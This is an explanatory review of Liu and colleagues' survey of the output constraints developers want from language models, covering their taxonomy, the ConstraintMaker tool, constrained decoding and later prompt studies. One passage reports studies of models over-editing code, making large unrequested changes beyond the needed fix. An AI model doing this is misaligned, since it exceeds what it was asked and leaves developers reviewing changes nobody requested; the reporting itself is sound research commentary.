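# "We Need Structured Output": Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues' study of the constraints people want on language model output

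## The question behind the study and how the survey was done

In the autumn of 2023, seven researchers at Google asked 51 people who build software on large language models what limits they wanted to place on the models' output. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that writes its output one small piece at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the answers in *We Need Structured Output*, a nine-page paper for CHI, a leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. They sorted the answers into six categories and built a prototype tool, ConstraintMaker, for setting limits on format.

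One respondent wanted a model to read a few passages and write a quiz about them, with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The quiz had to come back as JSON, a common text format for data made of named fields, and the respondent gave the names of the fields. With an invented question filled in, the output would look like this:

```
{
  "question": "Which planet is closest to the Sun?",
  "correct_answer": "Mercury",
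  "incorrect_answers": ["Venus", "Earth", "Mars"]
}
```

A quiz app can use this text directly. Its code looks up `correct_answer` and displays the value as the right option. But a standard JSON reader accepts only the data. If the model opens with "Here's a fun quiz for you!", the reader reports an error at the word "Here" and stops, although a person would see nothing wrong with the quiz. The app also breaks if the model writes `answer` where the code looks for `correct_answer`. Respondents who used models to label text had a similar complaint. They wanted only the word "Positive", because an explanation after it could cause problems in the code that used the output next.

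The study's main concept is the output constraint, a condition that a user or developer wants the model's output to meet. Examples include the field names in the quiz, a limit of 40 words, and an instruction to leave out personal information.

Michael Xieyang Liu, the first author, is a human-computer interaction researcher at Google DeepMind. Liu completed a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023 with a dissertation on tools that help people gather and organise what they find online. The co-authors are Carrie J. Cai, Lucas Dixon, Alexander J. Fiannaca, Terry Koo, Frederick Liu and Michael Terry.

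### Why a request in the prompt was not enough

A developer can ask for a quiz in JSON by adding "output only JSON, with these fields" to the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, but in 2023 this didn't guarantee that the output would be JSON. The model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The request for JSON is part of that text, so it makes an opening brace far more likely as the first token and "Here" far less likely, but it doesn't rule out any token. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that an unconstrained model can select any token next, including a curly brace where none belongs.

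Small risks add up over a long output. Suppose that at each step the model has a 99.9% chance of picking a token that keeps the format intact. The chance of getting through *n* tokens without a slip is then 0.999ⁿ, which for 200 tokens is about 82%. A developer who sent a thousand such requests a day would have some 180 broken replies to deal with. (The numbers are only an illustration. In practice the danger sits mostly at a few points, such as the very first token.)

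Measurements from the same months also showed that models often failed to follow instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts containing instructions that a simple program can check, such as a word limit, a choice from given options, or a reply entirely in JSON. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed every checkable instruction in 76.89% of the prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so in 43.07%. The team also computed a more lenient score, which ignores bold and italic marks and passes a reply if it would pass without its first or last line, such as an opening "Sure, here it is:". This raised GPT-4's score to 79.30% and PaLM 2 S's to 46.95%, so extra lines and markup explain only about a tenth of GPT-4's failed prompts. The prompts are synthetic, made by adding up to three instructions to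 a base task and rephrasing the result, so I would not use these percentages to estimate how often an actual product fails.

OpenAI introduced a "JSON mode" in 2023. It made valid JSON more likely, but it did not ensure that the output followed a JSON schema, which specifies the allowed fields and types. The quiz could come back as valid JSON with the wrong field names. On OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, the 2023 model gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%. However, the developer Willison recalled in *OpenAI*, a short blog note, that the company's earlier JSON options usually worked, though there was always a chance that the output would break the schema or not be JSON at all.

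A software component that only usually works is awkward, because somebody must write code for the remaining cases. Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023) heard a good deal about this problem when they interviewed 26 software engineers who were adding LLM assistants to products, for *Building Your Own Product Copilot*. One engineer had tried putting a JSON schema in the prompt. Sometimes it worked, and sometimes the model made up objects that did not fit the schema. The same engineer's team spent a long time trying to get a project's files and folders as a structured list, but the model kept reverting to a tree drawn in text characters. The team eventually gave up on the list and shipped code that reads the tree.

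This is a question about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend without harmful side effects. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) divide the near-term problem into specifying carefully what the system is for and ensuring that the system adopts the specification robustly. The quiz needs both, because the developer has to be able to say which fields are wanted and the model has to produce them every time. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) focus on the first part in *Interactive AI Alignment*. They use "specification alignment" for the process by which a person and an AI system agree on the desired outcome, and they point out that a request like "Write me a TODO app" leaves the programming language, platform and features open. Michael Terry and Lucas Dixon worked on both that paper and the survey. Terry also co-wrote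 the review by Shen and colleagues, and Liu helped organise an ICLR workshop on the same theme, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025). In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) argue that people's intentions are rarely complete or fully specifiable in advance, since users may not know what they want until they see what the system produces. A JSON schema is a rare exception, because the developer can write the whole form down beforehand and a program can check the output against it. It is therefore a useful test of whether models reliably produce what a precise specification asks for, and in 2023 they did not.

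### How the survey worked

Researchers already had several techniques for making models follow constraints, from extra training on specialised data to interventions in the choice of tokens. Liu and colleagues thought that this work dealt with a narrow range of constraints and paid little attention to what developers and users were actually trying to do. They set out three research questions:

1. What real-world use cases need, or would benefit from, constraints on LLM output?
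2. What are the benefits and effects of being able to apply them?
3. How would users like to state their constraints to a model?

To answer these questions, Liu and colleagues ran a two-week online survey of people who used an internal platform for prototyping prompts at a large technology company, which they do not name. The platform resembled OpenAI's Playground or Google AI Studio, web pages where a person types a prompt, adjusts a few settings and looks at the result. They chose it because its makers had designed it to attract people other than machine learning specialists. They advertised the survey on the platform's mailing list and paid each participant $10.

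An opening question screened out casual users. It offered four levels of experience, from having chatted with a bot such as ChatGPT or Bard to extensive prompt design, and only people who had worked on at least three prompts could continue. Of the 51 respondents, 62.7% chose the top level. Software engineers made up 58.8%, and the rest were consultants, analysts, researchers, designers and others, with no other role above 9.8%. The group was less varied than the choice of platform might have suggested. The purposes of their prompts were more evenly spread: 33.3% wrote mainly for consumers and end-users, 31.4% for other development teams, 29.4% for both, and 5.9% for exploratory research and analysis.

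The main part of the survey asked each person for three real use cases in which constraining the output would be necessary or helpful. For every case there were four questions:

- how the respondent would like to constrain the output, in free text
- a concrete example, also in free text
- whether the output had to match the constraint exactly or only approximately, with room to explain why
- how important the constraint was, on a five-point scale running from a nice extra, where current workarounds were fine, to essential for the respondent's workflow, again with room to explain

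None of these questions is directly about benefits, so the evidence on the second research question has to come from the descriptions and optional explanations, where people wrote about their workarounds and the drawbacks of those workarounds.

For the third question the survey turned to graphical user interfaces (GUIs), meaning buttons, sliders and menus in place of typed instructions. Respondents described in their own words when they would rather set a constraint through a GUI and when in natural language, and whether they would prefer some other way altogether. They also rated six sample constraints on a seven-point scale from "strongly prefer natural language" to "strongly prefer GUI". The samples were:

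- a length, such as exactly three words or no more than three paragraphs
- a format, such as JSON or a bulleted list
- a choice among "left-handed", "right-handed" and "ambidextrous"
- words or phrases to include or avoid
- topics to cover or avoid, or a restriction to certain code libraries
- a style, such as that of Yoda or Shakespeare

The authors count 134 unique cases, out of a possible 153 if each of the 51 people had supplied three. Liu read all the open answers and analysed them inductively, drawing themes from the answers themselves rather than from a list drawn up beforehand, and refined the themes in frequent discussions with the rest of the team. A case could go into more than one category.

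### What the answers can support

A survey like this is good at finding the kinds of needs people have and the reasons for them. The person who wanted the quiz described a real task and could say what the output had to look like, and one such answer is enough to show that the need exists. Most of the paper's interesting findings are of this kind.

The survey is much worse at showing how common a need is. The respondents all came from one company and chose to answer a message on a mailing list, and people who had recently had trouble with malformed JSON may well have been keener to answer than others. The paper does not give the size of the list, so the response rate is unknown. Because the survey asked for three cases where constraints would help, it cannot show how many developers are content without them. A category's share of the 134 cases is also a share of examples, not the share of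 people who had that need. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 51 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way on a figure near one half.

Liu and colleagues concede several of these points. They write that their findings mostly capture the views of industry professionals and may miss those of casual users who simply talk to a chatbot. They add that one corporation may not represent the industry, and that the large number of open-ended questions may have discouraged people from responding.

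Two omissions seem to me more regrettable, because Liu and colleagues could have avoided them. They asked respondents to rate how important each constraint was but don't report the ratings, so a reader can't tell which constraints people could not work without and which had an adequate workaround. They also report no measure of agreement with a second coder, someone who sorts the same answers independently to check whether the categories come out the same. Some answers could plausibly have been sorted differently. One respondent wanted HTML code without the standard boilerplate at the top. Liu and colleagues classed this as a constraint on content, under excluding specific terms or items, but I could as easily see it as a constraint on format. A few changes like that would shift the percentages but probably wouldn't eliminate a category.

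Liu and colleagues answer doubts about coverage by appealing to saturation. They say that new findings had stopped appearing towards the end of the two weeks, and that this suggests they had captured a comprehensive range of perspectives. That is a fair argument about the users of this platform, although they don't report when the last new theme appeared. It doesn't apply to people who were never on the mailing list. Parnin and colleagues provide some outside support, at least for the trouble with JSON. They drew 14 of their engineers from Microsoft and 12 from various other companies, and they too describe developers struggling to get output that a program could read.

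## What respondents wanted to constrain, and why

Respondents asked for valid JSON in about one in six of the 134 use cases. In the rest, the constraints ranged from the length of a video title to the subjects a phone company's chatbot may discuss. Liu and colleagues sort the constraints into six categories on two levels. Low-level constraints restrict the form of the output by setting its structure or length, or by requiring a choice from a fixed list. High-level constraints restrict its content or style, and include avoiding hallucination (usually meaning output that is false or unsupported).

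The paper reports only percentages, but each corresponds to a whole number of cases, and the table gives both. The last column shows whether most respondents wanted an exact or an approximate match.

| Category | What the model should do | Share | Cases | Example | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-level** | | | | | |
| Structured output | Follow a standard or custom format or template | 26.1% | 35 | Meeting notes in Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists | Exact |
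| Structured output | Return valid JSON, with chosen fields | 16.4% | 22 | JSON that a program sends on in a web request | Exact |
| Multiple choice | Pick from a fixed list | 23.9% | 32 | A student's answer is right, wrong or uncertain | Exact |
| Length | Keep to a target length | 16.4% | 22 | A YouTube Shorts title of at most 100 characters | Approximate |
| **High-level** | | | | | |
| Semantic | Leave out certain terms, items or actions | 8.2% | 11 | No personal information | Exact |
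| Semantic | Include or repeat certain content | 2.2% | 3 | An email that thanks the sender's manager | Exact |
| Semantic | Stay on a topic | 2.2% | 3 | A chatbot for the Indian phone company Airtel that discusses only Airtel | Exact |
| Semantic | Follow a grammar, dialect or context | 4.5% | 6 | Database queries in one dialect of SQL | Exact |
| Style | Keep to a style, tone or persona | 6.7% | 9 | Plain language without jargon | Approximate |
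| Preventing hallucination | Stay grounded and truthful | 8.2% | 11 | No invented study when the model can't find a real one | Exact |
| Preventing hallucination | Do only what the prompt asks | 4.5% | 6 | A summary without added advice | Exact |

### How to read the numbers

The shares add up to about 119% because one case could go into several categories. The 134 cases have 160 labels, 111 low-level and 49 high-level. Assuming that every case got at least one label, at most 26 have two or more. At least 85 cases, or 63%, have no high-level constraint, so most of the examples concern form alone.

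The sample was small and self-selected, and the wording of the question may have influenced this result. People asked how they would like to "constrain" a model's output probably think of formats and limits before factual accuracy. A developer whose chatbot gets facts wrong might not call the fix a constraint.

The small rows need particular care because a share of 2.2% is three cases, and the "exact" label beside it could be based on only two answers. Liu and colleagues don't report how the votes split in any row.

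Most respondents marked length constraints as approximate, yet the limits they describe are strict. YouTube limited Shorts titles to 100 characters, and a tweet could have 280. One respondent wanted summary bullets of fewer than 40 words, and had the model summarise again any bullet that came out longer. Others reported that text too long for its place on the screen is usually discarded. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since it offered only "exact match" and "approximate match". A title of 87 characters obeys a limit of 100 without matching it, so a person with a strict upper limit could reasonably have ticked either box. It's also possible that a large minority did want exactness, since respondents could have marked ten of the 22 cases exact and most would still have been approximate.

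Length also remains harder to guarantee than JSON. Anthropic's developer guide for the Claude models, *Structured outputs*, lists minimum and maximum text length among the unsupported features. Google's guide for the Gemini models, also called *Structured outputs*, offers limits on the number of items in a list but not on the length of a text. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lets a developer attach a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of permitted strings, which could limit a title to 100 characters. The title would then meet YouTube's limit, but it might end in the middle of a word.

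The division between low-level and high-level constraints only roughly matches the division between what software can and can't enforce. Liu and colleagues class the choice of SQL dialect as high-level, even though SQL has a formal grammar and a program can check whether a query is well formed. Length is low-level, but two of the three companies leave it to the model.

### Fields, labels and improvisation

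One of the three findings Liu and colleagues single out is that valid JSON wasn't enough for respondents. Models had become much better at producing it on request, and some respondents said that showing the model a few examples of the fields they wanted worked "fairly well". But they still wanted a guarantee of the field names, which programs like the quiz app depend on.

OpenAI later measured the difference between following a schema "fairly well" and guaranteeing it. Its August 2024 model, trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93% on the company's own test. Adding constrained decoding, which at each step blocks any token that would break the schema, raised the score to 100%. Anthropic and Google now offer schema enforcement too, so this wish has largely been met.

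With OpenAI or Google, a developer can require a list of exactly three wrong answers for the quiz. Anthropic supports a minimum list length of only zero or one, so the developer would have to define three separate fields. A refusal on safety grounds, or a reply that reaches the output token limit, can still break the schema. A schema can require `correct_answer` to contain text, but it can't ensure that the text is "Mercury" rather than "Venus". Google advises developers to validate the values even when the JSON is correct.

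The study also found that models can add an explanation when the developer wants only a label. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra prose to training, since companies commonly train models to be conversational and detailed, which suits a person in a chat but gets in the way of a program. They conclude that developers need a way to set such constraints outside the prompt, so that a general-purpose model can also return only a label. This cause is plausible, but the survey couldn't test it because it didn't compare models with and without that training.

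Fixed lists are now a standard feature as well. Google Cloud's *Structured output* uses almost the same example as the survey: a developer who expects "positive" or "negative" can stop the model from answering "good" or "bad". Claude, however, may return a listed value with different capitalization. In Anthropic's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" but the output reads "Conversation Topic 3". This raises no error, and a case-sensitive comparison of the two strings will find no match.

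A fixed list also forces the model to choose, so the respondent who graded students' answers was sensible to include "uncertain" among the options. A model restricted to "right" and "wrong" has to pick one even when the answer is ambiguous, and the program that receives the label can't detect that neither option fit.

The study's last finding is that respondents wanted the output to stick to the input they supplied. A search for "fall jackets" should return clothing. Given the sentence "Obama was born in 1961", the model should repeat it with marks around the name and change nothing else. One respondent wanted a model only to add debug statements to a method, a named block of code, to print information that helps a developer follow the program as it runs. The model often changed other syntax too.

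Liu and colleagues group this complaint with made-up facts under preventing hallucination, which stretches the meaning of "hallucination". Unrequested advice at the end of a summary may be true, but someone still has to delete it. Unrequested changes to code make more work, because a developer who expected three new print statements must review every other line that changed.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) shows that models still over-edit, meaning they fix a bug correctly but change more code than the fix requires. In one task that could be fixed with a single line, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines of checks and conversions that no test needed. Several leading models, including GPT-5.5, fixed bugs at competitive rates but made needlessly large edits. *CROCODIL* (2026) reports a related pattern in four open-weight models, which changed other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 pairings.

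Prompting reduced excess editing in *When Models Edit Too Much* but didn't do so consistently in *CROCODIL*. Both results may well be right, since the first paper used deliberately planted bugs and the second used changes to real Rust projects. Training worked in both. A reward for small, successful edits roughly halved the size of the changes that Olmo3 7B, a small open model, made to code.

For the debug statements, the developer can solve the problem without a better model by asking for a JSON list of line numbers and print statements, then having an ordinary program insert them. The model never rewrites the method, so it can't alter the rest of it. This turns "change nothing else" from a high-level request into a format constraint, which constrained decoding can enforce. The model may still choose a bad line or write a print statement that breaks something.

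### What respondents expected to gain

Liu and colleagues also collected the benefits that people expected from reliable constraints, but nobody in the study measured a product's costs, failures or users before and after adding a constraint.

Developers hoped above all for less trial and error. They said that finding the right wording for an output format took a lot of time, and some requested several responses and looked through them for a valid one. A guaranteed format would save the money and waiting time spent on extra requests. The savings depend on how often the prompt fails. If it works four times in five, trying until it succeeds takes 1.25 requests on average, which raises the bill by a quarter.

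One respondent guessed that a future feature might save "dozens of hours of work per week" on testing prompts. Two dozen hours would be more than half of a 40-hour week. The paper doesn't make clear whether this means one person's hours or a team's, and a guess is weak evidence of the actual saving. It does suggest that this respondent found the existing process very tiresome.

Respondents also wanted to write less repair code. They spoke of "massaging" the output after it arrived, and of custom logic to match, filter and verify it. GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output*, a later account from outside the survey, describes a similar problem. A team used Gemini to divide news programmes into stories, and some versions of its prompt left up to half the JSON objects invalid, despite a growing library of cleaning routines. After the team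 supplied a schema, the output became nearly flawless and could go straight to other programs. This is one team's recollection rather than a controlled comparison, but the change it describes is large. Developers still need some code to check for refusals, unfinished replies and wrong values.

A guaranteed format would also make it safer to pass output to other programs. Respondents who generated code wanted it to run and to call only the methods specified in the prompt. Another respondent was generating plot descriptions to train a model to predict the film, and needed them to leave out the title. Otherwise the new model could find the answer in the description, and the respondent considered such data "unusable". Breaking this content constraint is as serious as producing broken JSON, although an ordinary program can at least search each description for the title.

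Companies often move to newer or cheaper models, and a prompt that produces well-formatted output from one model may not do so from the next. Respondents hoped that a constraint specified separately from the prompt would carry over: "if I switch model, I get the formatting immediately". Liu and colleagues suggest that models should accept constraints independently of the prompt, which would then contain only the task.

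OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now accept a schema in its own field, but each supports a different part of the JSON schema language. OpenAI allows a minimum and maximum for a number, while Anthropic returns an error if a schema includes either. Google Cloud ignores any field it doesn't support and processes the request anyway, which seems more dangerous because a developer who moves a schema there could lose a constraint without noticing. The basic structure of the quiz would carry over to any of the three, but finer limits might not.

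The benefits for users are less certain, partly because it was developers who described them in the survey. Some are straightforward, such as text of a predictable length fitting its box on the screen. One respondent worried that too much variation would overwhelm the user and clutter the interface. Others hoped to stop models from repeating or inventing personal information, and expected more accurate tools to win people's trust. One argued that users won't put more time into tools that aren't accurate.

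Privacy and trust depend mostly on high-level constraints and much less on control over format. A schema can leave out a field for phone numbers, but it can't stop the model from putting someone's number in a free-text summary. A badly designed schema can even encourage the model to make things up. Google Cloud explains that when a field is required but the prompt lacks the information to fill it, the model answers mainly from its training data. Google suggests allowing an empty value. In its example, a model converts a written weather forecast into JSON. The forecast gives no wind speed for Tuesday, but because the schema allows an empty value, the model doesn't have to make up a number.

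## How people wanted to state constraints, and the tool built for it

Respondents tended to prefer a GUI for low-level constraints and natural language for high-level ones. This finding, the main answer to the survey's third question, comes from their ratings of six sample constraints. Three concerned form (length, format and a fixed choice), and the other three concerned content or style (words, topics or code libraries, and persona). Liu and colleagues plot the ratings in a bar chart and describe the pattern in one sentence, but they report no averages or statistical test, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

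The samples also don't cleanly separate the two levels. One combined topics and code libraries in the same question, so a developer who wanted a checklist for permitted libraries and a sentence for forbidden topics would have had to give one rating for both. One respondent gave "use only items x,y,z" as an example of a constraint that suited a GUI, which looks much like a list of libraries. People seem to have wanted a GUI for anything they could count or list, regardless of its level in the taxonomy.

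### Ease and enforcement

Some respondents preferred a GUI because it was convenient. Pressing a JSON button is easier than typing "output as JSON" in every prompt, and moving a slider is quicker than retyping a number to try several values. A menu also shows newcomers what is possible. One respondent, who had worked with image generators, learned that the model could produce illustrations when they saw "Illustration" in a list of styles.

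Reliability was another reason. One respondent thought a model would be much more likely to follow a "boolean" output type (true or false) chosen in a GUI than a written request for a yes or no.

People preferred natural language for vague constraints, such as "respond in a cheerful manner", and for those that wouldn't fit into a form, such as a long description of the background or a choice among very many options. They also found natural language more familiar, and one said that learning to use a GUI might be more tedious than typing.

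These answers mix the ease of stating a constraint with the belief that the model will follow it. A GUI doesn't enforce anything by itself. A JSON button could just add "output as JSON" to the prompt, which would be no more reliable than typing the words. Software could also turn a typed "answer yes or no" into a rule that blocks every other answer. The survey didn't ask people to suppose that both methods were equally reliable, so part of the preference for GUIs may really be a preference for enforcement. If typed requests were just as dependable, the person who liked sliders would probably still like them, but the person who wanted the boolean setting might not care.

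### ConstraintMaker

Liu and colleagues then built a tool that combines a GUI with actual enforcement. ConstraintMaker is a web page where the user types a prompt in one place and sets the format in another, using a small set of building blocks:

- a JSON object
- a multiple choice
- a list
- an ordered list
- "some text", where the model writes freely

Users can combine blocks and open a block to edit its details, such as the fields of a JSON object. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a video game character's name and age, the names of the character's three children, and whether the player can control the character.

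ConstraintMaker converts the blocks into a regex. For a simpler character without children, and with invented field names, the regex might look like this:

```
\{"name": "[^"]+", "age": [0-9]+, "playable": (true|false)\}
```

Here `[^"]+` matches one or more characters other than a quotation mark, `[0-9]+` matches one or more digits, and the vertical bar separates alternatives. Output with an age of "forty" or a friendly sentence before the opening brace doesn't match. The paper describes the model behind the tool only as "GPT-3.5-class", roughly the level of the model in the first version of ChatGPT.

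### How constrained decoding works

The regex takes effect while the model is writing:

1. Before the model starts, software converts the regex into a finite-state machine. This is a set of states connected by arrows, and the label on each arrow is a piece of text that leads from one state to the next.
2. The software looks up which tokens have an arrow leading out of the current state.
3. The model computes its usual probability for every token, and the software sets the probability of all the tokens without an arrow to zero. This step is called masking.
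4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, follows its arrow to a new state, and returns to step 2.

The regex `Positive|Negative|Neutral` limits the label for a film review to one of three words. This example assumes that each word is a single token, and the probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | 0 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.60 |
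| Negative | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The probabilities of the three permitted labels add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 makes the total 1 again. If the software picks "Positive", the machine moves to a state where the output can only end, so the model can't add the explanation that respondents complained about.

The output will always be one of the three labels, but it may be the wrong one. Masking doesn't change the ratio between the permitted labels' probabilities, so "Positive" remains twice as likely as "Negative". Even if the review is negative, software that samples from these probabilities will return "Positive" 60% of the time.

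Masking can also change the answer, because it works on one token at a time. Suppose "Sure" would always have led to "Sure, this review is negative." The model would then have called the review negative in 65% of its replies without the constraint (0.50 + 0.15), but does so in only 30% with it.

### Tokens that don't line up with the format

Real tokens are less convenient than the ones in this example. A model's vocabulary may split "Negative" into two tokens, and it may also contain tokens that join the end of one part of a format to the start of the next. Two of the survey's authors, Terry Koo and Frederick Liu, worked on this problem with Luheng He. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give an example with two commands that a model might write, `foo(123)` and `bar(456)`. The model can produce each command from two different sequences of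 tokens:

| Command | Does a token cross the opening bracket? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `foo(123)` | Yes, `o(1` | 0.4 |
| `bar(456)` | No | 0.3 |
| `foo(123)` | No | 0.2 |
| `bar(456)` | Yes, `r(4` | 0.1 |

The model gives `foo(123)` the highest single score and the higher total, 0.6 against 0.4. A simple constraint system might forbid tokens that cross the bracket, because they are awkward to handle. That removes the first and last rows, so `bar(456)` wins by 0.3 to 0.2, and the output is correctly formatted but the wrong command.

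Koo and colleagues avoid this by building a second machine that converts tokens into their characters and joining it to the machine made from the regex. The combined machine accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when their text matches the regex, however that text is divided into tokens. If the regex requires "foo" one or more times and then "d", the model may use the single token "food", which covers both parts. The paper includes a proof that the method is correct.

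The first machine depends only on the format, and the second depends only on the model's vocabulary. A developer can therefore switch models and keep the same regex, and with it the formatting, as one respondent had hoped to do. Koo and colleagues extend the approach from regexes to formal grammars, which can describe the syntax of most programming languages.

The method is also fast. Koo and colleagues compared it with Outlines, an open-source tool that uses a technique similar to ConstraintMaker's. Outlines took tens of seconds to prepare a JSON constraint, while their method took a few milliseconds. Both added negligible delay once generation began. The difference matters most to someone trying out formats, since each change requires preparing the constraint again.

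Koo and colleagues also tested two small open models from Google on difficult science questions. Without constraints, Gemma-2B followed the required format in 9% of its replies and Gemma-7B in 65%. With constraints, both reached 100%. These figures measure only the format of the replies.

One addition to the system, "substring of", addresses part of a high-level constraint. It restricts the output to a passage copied exactly from a given text, such as the user's message, and Koo and colleagues suggest using it to reduce hallucination. A developer could use it to stop a chatbot from inventing quotations from a manual. But a quotation could still mislead, since the model could copy "cause drowsiness" from the sentence "The drug does not cause drowsiness".

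### What the user tests found

Five people who considered themselves experts in prompting tried ConstraintMaker in informal sessions of about 30 minutes each. Liu and colleagues also experimented with it and revised it as they went.

The testers liked specifying the task separately from the format. They found this more intuitive than ordinary prompting and better at getting consistent results, and they expected to reuse a format in other prompts.

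The tool originally showed the regex beside the building blocks. Liu and colleagues noticed that this distracted non-technical users, so they added a button to hide it. More advanced users often wanted to adjust the regex, for instance to change the bullets in a list from "-" to "*", so the team made it editable. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the five testers were non-technical, and it may have been only one or two.

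One tester wanted a short story followed by a list of suggestions for improving it. A free-text block and a list block worked better with the labels "Short story:" and "Suggestions:" in front of them. The team therefore added an "exact text" block, which puts the user's own words into the output. The improvement makes sense because the inserted words become part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. Besides fixing the layout, they indicate what the model should write, which the prompt normally does.

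Testers also asked for a tool that would suggest constraints from the prompt. If someone requested a video game character, for example, it could offer a JSON object with the right fields. Liu and colleagues propose this as future work and concede that creating constraints by hand was somewhat cumbersome. I think this is the most promising idea in this part of the paper, because people could say what they want in ordinary language and then check the formal rule that the software would enforce.

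The sessions were a reasonable way to improve the prototype, but weak evidence that it helps people. Nobody compared ConstraintMaker with ordinary prompting under controlled conditions, or measured time saved, errors prevented or output quality.

The tool also covered only some of what respondents had asked for. It had no block for length, although 22 of the 134 use cases involved a length constraint, and it didn't handle high-level constraints such as tone or truthfulness. Some length limits would have been easy to add to a regex. For example, Koo and colleagues give a pattern for the heading "Summary:" followed by three to five bullets.

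Liu and several of the same colleagues later built a GUI for stating vaguer requirements (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, *Gensors*, 2025). Twelve people used it to set up camera-based sensors by dividing a question, such as whether a desk is messy, into separate criteria. They rated their ability to work out and communicate their requirements at 6.42 out of 7, against 4.17 with an ordinary prompt editor. The system also suggested criteria, which made many people designing a sensor for dangers to toddlers realise they had forgotten uncovered electrical outlets.

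### A separate field for constraints

Some respondents preferred a GUI but had to type their constraints into the prompt because of limitations in the API, the interface their software used to reach the model. Others wanted to refer to something too large for a prompt, such as a database or vocabulary. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate API field for output constraints could help, perhaps with a formal language for writing them.

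OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer schema fields that fit this proposal. OpenAI's is called `response_format` or `text.format`, depending on the interface, Anthropic's is `output_config.format`, and Google Cloud's is `response_schema`. There is no evidence that the survey led to any of these. OpenAI already had its JSON mode in 2023, and in its 2024 announcement it credited five open-source libraries, including Outlines, as inspiration.

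OpenAI's system can enforce some formats that ConstraintMaker could not. It converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth, such as a web page whose sections contain further sections. An ordinary regex can't describe unlimited nesting. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* also announces support for schemas with this kind of nesting, called recursive schemas, but Anthropic lists them as unsupported.

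OpenAI and Anthropic can also enforce a schema when a model calls a tool (asks other software to perform an action). This would help the respondent whose voice assistant had to call only certain methods with suitable arguments, though the assistant could still choose the wrong permitted method.

Anthropic doesn't apply the constraint to the reasoning Claude can produce before its answer. In the film review example, the model could discuss the review freely and then choose one of the three labels. This should reduce the problem with "Sure", because the model no longer has to commit to a label with its first token.

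People who want to constrain output to a very large vocabulary still mostly can't. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 fixed options in a schema. Anthropic rejects schemas that are too complex and stops preparing any that takes more than 180 seconds. It also limits a request to 24 optional fields, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar.

The new fields don't completely separate the format from the prompt either, because enforcement works best when the model is also told the format. Anthropic automatically adds instructions that explain the format to the model, and OpenAI recommends clear field names to improve the output. In OpenAI's older JSON mode, the developer must still ask for JSON in words. Otherwise the model may produce blank space, which JSON allows between elements, until it reaches the token limit.

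An API field doesn't necessarily give people the buttons they wanted. According to one version of Google Cloud's guide, developers can set a schema only through the API, not in the company's web console, so a respondent who wanted to press a JSON button there would have to write code instead.

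## What later observation and experiments show

Developers who publish an application's code usually publish its prompts too, so researchers can compare what these developers ask models for with what the survey's respondents said they wanted. Two later studies collected such prompts from GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) examined 2,163 prompt templates, which are prompts with gaps for the user's text. The templates come from a January 2024 snapshot, a few months after the survey, and from projects that were at least somewhat popular and recently updated. Of these templates, 39.7% include an output format or style, and 35.7% include other restrictions. JSON is the most common format apart from ordinary text.

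Most developers who ask for JSON also care about the fields, as the survey found. About 64% of the JSON templates name the fields, and the rest only ask for JSON. On 15 test prompts, adding field names raised GPT-4o's average score for keeping to a consistent format from 3.21 to 4.86 out of 5.

*Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, August 2026) gathered a much larger collection of 57,640 prompts. It counted any restriction, negative instruction, or requirement about format, style or design as a constraint. The average prompt has 2.28 constraints, though 27.4% of prompts have none and nearly 14% have five or more. The most in any one prompt is 155.

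The two studies' results are compatible, although 72.6% of the prompts in the larger collection have a constraint and only 35.7% of the templates in the smaller one do. Mao and colleagues, who studied the templates, count format requirements separately from constraints. Between 39.7% and 75.4% of their templates have one or the other, depending on how far the two groups overlap, and 72.6% falls within that range.

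Both teams used language models to label the prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. When Basmov and colleagues had an expert check 100 prompts, about 90% of the instruction-type labels were right. Both collections consist of public code, and the larger one covers only Python files that call a model in one of two common ways. Prompts in private company products, which many of the survey's respondents were probably building, may look different.

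### Why developers write so many exclusions

Telling the model what to leave out seems far more common in real prompts than in the survey, but the three figures measure different things.

| Source | Exclusions | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8.2% | Use cases where someone wanted to exclude terms, items or actions |
| Mao and colleagues | 46.0% | Constraints found in templates, with format requirements counted separately |
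| Basmov and colleagues | About 31% | Prompts with at least one negative instruction |

The survey sorted constraints by purpose, while the GitHub studies mostly sorted them by wording. "Don't try to make up an answer" is an exclusion in the templates, but Liu and colleagues would have put it under preventing hallucination. If none of their 17 hallucination labels shared a case with their 11 exclusions, the two together would make up 21% of the survey's cases. The survey's format and multiple-choice categories probably account for some of the remaining gap, because a developer who wants only a label will often write "no other text" in the prompt.

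The most copied prompt in the larger collection, which appeared 580 times before Basmov and colleagues removed duplicates, shows the same overlap. It instructs the model to answer in detail from a supplied text and to admit when the answer isn't there, and adds "do not provide a wrong answer". So many identical copies probably come from a tutorial, which makes them better evidence of how prompts spread than of 580 separate needs.

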